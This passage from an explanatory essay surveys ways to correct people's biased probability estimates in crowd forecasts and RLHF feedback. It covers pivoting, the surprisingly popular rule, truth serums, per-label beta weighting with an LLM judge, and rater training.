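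The rule alone can't explain that accuracy, since 5 and 95 per cent add up to 100 per cent just as 1 and 99 per cent do. The embeddings must have contained information about the true probabilities that the models didn't fully use in their stated answers. Where the training text misrepresents those probabilities, the embeddings may not contain that information.

### Why averaging fails when people share the same news

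Other people's estimates are a second source of outside knowledge. Averaging them reduces independent errors but not shared ones, such as those people pick up from reading the same newspapers.

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, describes a simple model of this. Everyone has the same shared information, and some people also have private information that is right on average. Let m be the average weight that the crowd gives to private information. For a large crowd,

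average estimate = (1 − m) × shared estimate + m × truth

Suppose the news suggests that 6 per cent of homes are burgled each year, the true figure is 1 per cent, and m, the weight on the true figure, is 0.4. The average estimate is then 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 per cent, whether the crowd has a hundred people or a million.

The usual remedy is recalibration, which uses records of what happened after earlier forecasts. If events that people rated at 5 per cent happened 1 per cent of the time, an engineer can replace future ratings of 5 per cent with 1 per cent. This requires many similar events with known outcomes. It also gives every event with the same rating the same correction, even though availability distorts some ratings more than others. Suppose people rate both burglary and storm damage at 5 per cent, when the true figures are 1 and 5 per cent. If the records contain equal numbers of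 each, recalibration changes both ratings to 3 per cent. The new forecasts are calibrated, because 3 per cent of the events happen overall, but the forecast for burglary is three times the true figure and the forecast for storm damage is too low.

Palley and Soll proposed a remedy that needs no outcomes in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. They ask each person for an estimate and also for a prediction of the average estimate that everyone else will give. People with only shared information expect others to agree with them. People with private information know that many others lack it, so they predict an average closer to the shared estimate than their own answer is. In Rilling's model,

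average prediction = (1 − m²) × shared estimate + m² × truth

For burglary, this is 0.84 × 6 + 0.16 × 1 = 5.2 per cent. The crowd's average of 4 per cent is lower than the crowd expected, which suggests that private information supports a lower estimate. Palley and Soll's method, called pivoting, therefore moves the estimate further down. Moving it by the 1.2-point gap gives 2.8 per cent. Rilling recommends moving it twice as far, which gives 1.6 per cent. The ideal step is the gap divided by m, which gives an estimate of exactly 1 per cent, but the engineer doesn't know m.

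Rilling proves that twice the gap is the largest fixed step that, whatever m is, never gives a large crowd a higher expected squared error than simple averaging. This version beat the simple average on all 12 sets of real judgements, and beat all the rival methods on eight. The typical error fell by 27 per cent in one task about biased coins and by 9 per cent for calorie counts, but by less than 1 per cent for a round of basketball games.

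The method depends on people's private information being right on average. If everyone relies only on the news, m is zero and the average estimate and the average prediction are both 6 per cent. There is then no gap between them, so pivoting leaves the estimate unchanged. If people's private memories exaggerate burglary too, pivoting moves the estimate towards those memories.

Peker and Wilkening's *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* combines the two ideas by using people's beliefs about one another's beliefs to recalibrate a crowd's forecast.

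### The "surprisingly popular" answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that more people give than the crowd predicts, for questions with a few possible answers. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people said yes, because it is a large and famous city. The minority who knew that the capital is Harrisburg also expected most people to say yes, so "no" was more common than the crowd predicted, and the method correctly chooses it.

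Prelec and his co-authors show why votes and confidence aren't enough, using two simplified questions with ideally rational voters. Each voter knows how common each answer would be if yes were correct and if no were correct, but doesn't know which is correct.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
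| Average confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes answers predicted by those who answer yes | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes answers predicted by those who answer no | 71% | 25% |
| Average predicted share of yes answers | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, so any rule that uses only those must give both questions the same answer and get one wrong. The predictions differ because voters know that many people would answer yes to the Philadelphia question even if yes were wrong.

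The rule might help with errors caused by availability. In the 1978 study of causes of death, only 20 per cent of the students correctly said that strokes kill more people than accidents. The rule would have chosen strokes if the students had, on average, expected fewer than 20 per cent to give that answer. This is plausible if the people who knew the mortality figures also knew that most others didn't.

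Prelec and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about how people reason, the rule selects the best answer given all the evidence people hold. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) states that this guarantee holds as the crowd grows without limit. It also notes that using the rule directly on rankings would require each person to predict how common every possible ranking will be. For five risks, that means 120 predictions, so the paper explores ways to use partial votes and predictions instead.

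The guarantee covers only the evidence that people hold, so the rule can't correct a mistake that nobody in the crowd has reason to doubt. If people find the prediction task too hard and guess 50 per cent, the result moves towards that of an ordinary majority vote.

In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions where people also gave their confidence, it made 24 per cent fewer errors than voting weighted by confidence. Compared with majority voting, it reduced errors most on state capitals, by 48 per cent, and by only 14 per cent on general knowledge.

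The art price test is the closest of these to a problem with probabilities. Professionals know that expensive works are rare and sensibly allow for this, so a majority vote counts the same base rate once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, an individual professional had a 30 per cent chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10 per cent of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when about 25 per cent of voters chose one.

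Forecasts are harder than these questions, which all had answers that somebody could already know. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested the rule on future events in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* and compared it with the forecasts of FiveThirtyEight, a website that uses statistical models.

| Events and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
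|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all participants | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| 216 football games, top scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 election races, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| 110 election races, top scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The rule's largest advantage over majority voting was about three election races out of 110, which could easily be luck. It did slightly better than the majority among people who had shown they knew the subject, but worse than the majority among people in the election study who merely described themselves as extremely knowledgeable. FiveThirtyEight did better in every row, so a model that uses data such as polls, where available, is probably a better source for p than people's predictions about each other.

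It is also hard to know in advance which way of combining forecasts will work. *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues, 2026) collected aggregation methods from 129 research teams and applied them to forecasts in four domains over six months. The researchers present it as a challenge to the idea that we can predict how well such methods will perform.

### Paying for honest answers

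Someone who wants a particular answer to win could cheat the surprisingly popular rule by predicting that few people will choose it. Prelec's earlier Bayesian truth serum discourages this by paying people for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be surprisingly common. The score for an answer is

log(actual share who gave the answer / predicted share)

Rutchick and colleagues give the example of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Suppose 30 per cent of people correctly say west, and the crowd predicted that 11.5 per cent would. Each person's score is the natural logarithm of the actual share giving their answer divided by the predicted share, so people who say west score about 0.96 and people who say east score about −0.23. In theory, each person gets the best expected score by answering honestly.

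The payment doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so the method is useful for questions that nobody can check. But it rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so a person who sincerely overestimates burglary has no reason to change the estimate.

A proper scoring rule also rewards honest probabilities, but it compares them with what happens. The squared penalty is one example, since people expect the smallest penalty when they report the probability they believe. As with the earlier bets, the reported probability can mislead if money is worth more to the person in one outcome than in the other. If a person believes the probability is q and the true probability is p, the average penalty for an honest answer is (q − p)² + p × (1 − p), so people with more accurate beliefs receive smaller penalties over many events. An engineer could use these scores to choose raters, and the raters could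 use them to learn.

Learning from scores is slow when the harm is rare. Someone who puts the chance of burglary at 5 per cent expects about five burglaries in 100 homes over a year. If the true figure is 1 per cent and only one home is burgled, they should doubt their estimate, because a 5 per cent chance would produce one burglary or none only about 4 per cent of the time. If someone puts the chance of a gas leak at 1 in 1,000, it would take about 3,000 homes without a leak to give similarly strong evidence against their estimate. One householder will never have that much data, though an insurer might.

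### Flagging suspect labels

Instead of correcting people's probabilities, an engineer can leave the labels as they are and give less weight to those that look biased. Horter and colleagues developed this approach in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability, D, that a person's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The label then gets its own value of beta:

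beta = logistic(k × (t − D))

Here t is the value of D at which beta falls to 0.5, and k controls how sharply beta falls as D rises. In the main experiment t was 0.4 and k was 30, so a label with a D of 0.3 gets a beta of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets 0.05. A label with a beta close to zero has little influence on what the reward model learns.

The main dataset consisted of multiple-choice questions designed to expose 29 cognitive biases. The researchers simulated biased raters instead of collecting labels from people, creating three labels that favoured the biased answer for every one that favoured the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used that model to train a language model.

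| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Language model before this training | 42.4% |
| Trained with beta fixed at 1 | 1.8% |
| Trained with a separate beta for each label | 67.6% |

No single beta for all the labels could have solved the problem. Three out of four labels favour the biased answer, so the reward model fits best when it gives that answer a 75 per cent chance of being preferred. To do that, it must give the biased answer the higher reward, and changing beta changes only the size of the gap. If labels can have different betas, the correct answer gets the higher reward when the beta on its label is more than three times the beta on each biased label.

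The method did better when fewer labels were wrong. The trained model answered correctly 82.7 per cent of the time when there were equal numbers of biased and correct labels, and 53.5 per cent of the time when there were five biased labels for each correct one.

The judge has to assess the answer a person chose, not only whether the question is tricky. In a test on a smaller dataset, a version that scored only the question got 9.4 per cent right, about the same as training with a fixed beta, while a version that scored only the chosen answer got 54.6 per cent. A likely reason is that giving less weight to every label on a tricky question also gives less weight to the labels from people who answered it correctly.

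### Where the judge's information comes from

Horter and colleagues say their system learned to avoid biases without privileged information about them. This is true of the reward model, which never saw which label was correct, but information about the truth entered the system in other ways. The judge had learned from its own training what these biases look like. The researchers chose k and t by testing how well different values separated correct answers from biased ones on a validation set. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores for those.

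The improvement tended to be larger for the types of bias that the judge identified more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.84. For all 21 types that the judge identified correctly more than 85 per cent of the time, the improvement over the fixed-beta model was more than 80 percentage points. For the four types on which it was right less than 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance, the improvement was at most 1 point, but the judge did no further damage.

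A judge can recognise the conjunction fallacy from the wording alone, but it would need crime and plumbing records to know that a householder is overestimating burglary relative to burst pipes. If the judge learned about burglary from the same newspapers as the householder, it may not notice the error.

Even a judge with perfect records could mistake an unusual value for a bias. Suppose a householder prefers a gas valve to a cheaper precaution that prevents more deaths. The judge might flag the choice as overestimating the risk of an explosion, when the householder knows the odds but especially dreads dying that way. The method would then give less weight to a genuine preference.

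Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide what is true despite people's explicit feedback risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret feedback only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally, and that a system used by many people shouldn't pass human biases on to them. This defence works well for the Linda problem, where the popular answer is wrong whatever anyone values. It is much weaker for choices about rare harms, because experiments showing that people in general misjudge risks don't show that this householder misjudged the risk in this choice.

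### Giving people the figures

An engineer who knows p can tell the raters its value. If they believe it, the learner can correctly treat q as equal to p in any feedback they give afterwards, without inferring what they believed before.

The elf experiment is good evidence that such information changes feedback. But people may not fully accept a figure that conflicts with a vivid memory. If the householder lowers their estimate of the chance of burglary only halfway, from 5 per cent to 3 instead of 1, the learner infers a harm of £3,000 instead of £1,000. Probability weighting can distort what people will pay even if they accept the figure.

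Frequency wording helps people combine figures they already have, as it did in Cosmides and Tooby's version of the medical problem, which gave the base rate and the test's accuracy. A householder asked how many of 100 homes will have a burglary is given no such figures, so the answer still depends on what the householder remembers. Warning people about bias didn't help in the 1978 study.

### Showing people the outcomes

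The hindsight feedback described earlier shows raters what happened, so they don't have to predict it. But it can miss rare harms, depending on how the engineer collects it. Suppose each of 100 raters watches one walk along the cliff path and one through the valley. On average, 98 of them see a safe cliff walk and prefer it. They would prefer it even if a slip carried a penalty of 5,000 points, which would bring the cliff path's average to −110, against −30 for the valley. If the learner treats these answers as preferences between the two paths, it learns that the cliff path is better but learns almost nothing about how bad a slip is.

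Numerical ratings would avoid this problem, because the very low scores for the few walks with a slip would lower the cliff path's average by the right amount. A learner could also attach each comparison to the outcome the rater saw and use records to find how common that outcome is. Both methods work only if the data include enough slips, and there is a 13 per cent chance that 100 walks will include none.

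### Changing the question or training the raters

An engineer can also try to stop people from forecasting when they compare clips. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests whether people can learn to judge clips the way a learning system assumes they do. If raters count only the rewards inside each clip, as the summed-reward model assumes, false beliefs about what happens after the clip ends no longer affect their answers.

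The researchers taught people a delivery game played on a grid, including how many points each event was worth. They then compared a control group with groups they steered towards either summed reward or Knox and colleagues' regret measure.

| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Did answers move towards summed reward? | Did answers move towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's summed reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
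| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, then collected answers in another | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

For summed reward, the researchers changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" Engineers can easily make this change, but its effect was small. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the player to a random place, neither of two new wordings significantly moved answers towards the model the researchers intended.

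When people's answers fitted the assumed model better, the learned reward function was usually better too, but not always. People who learned to calculate summed reward gave answers that fitted the summed-reward model well, yet the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly. The paper attributes this to identifiability, meaning that the answers didn't narrow down the reward function enough. Removing forecasts from people's answers also removes any information about their goals that the learner could have drawn from those forecasts.

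Displaying the totals had clear effects, but the engineer must already know the reward function to do it. Teaching people is more practical, though the training in regret didn't carry over to the second game. The researchers suspect that people were tired from learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game.

These experiments did not test misjudged probabilities, because people learned the rules of each game before they answered. People also answered soon after the training, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would last through weeks of labelling.
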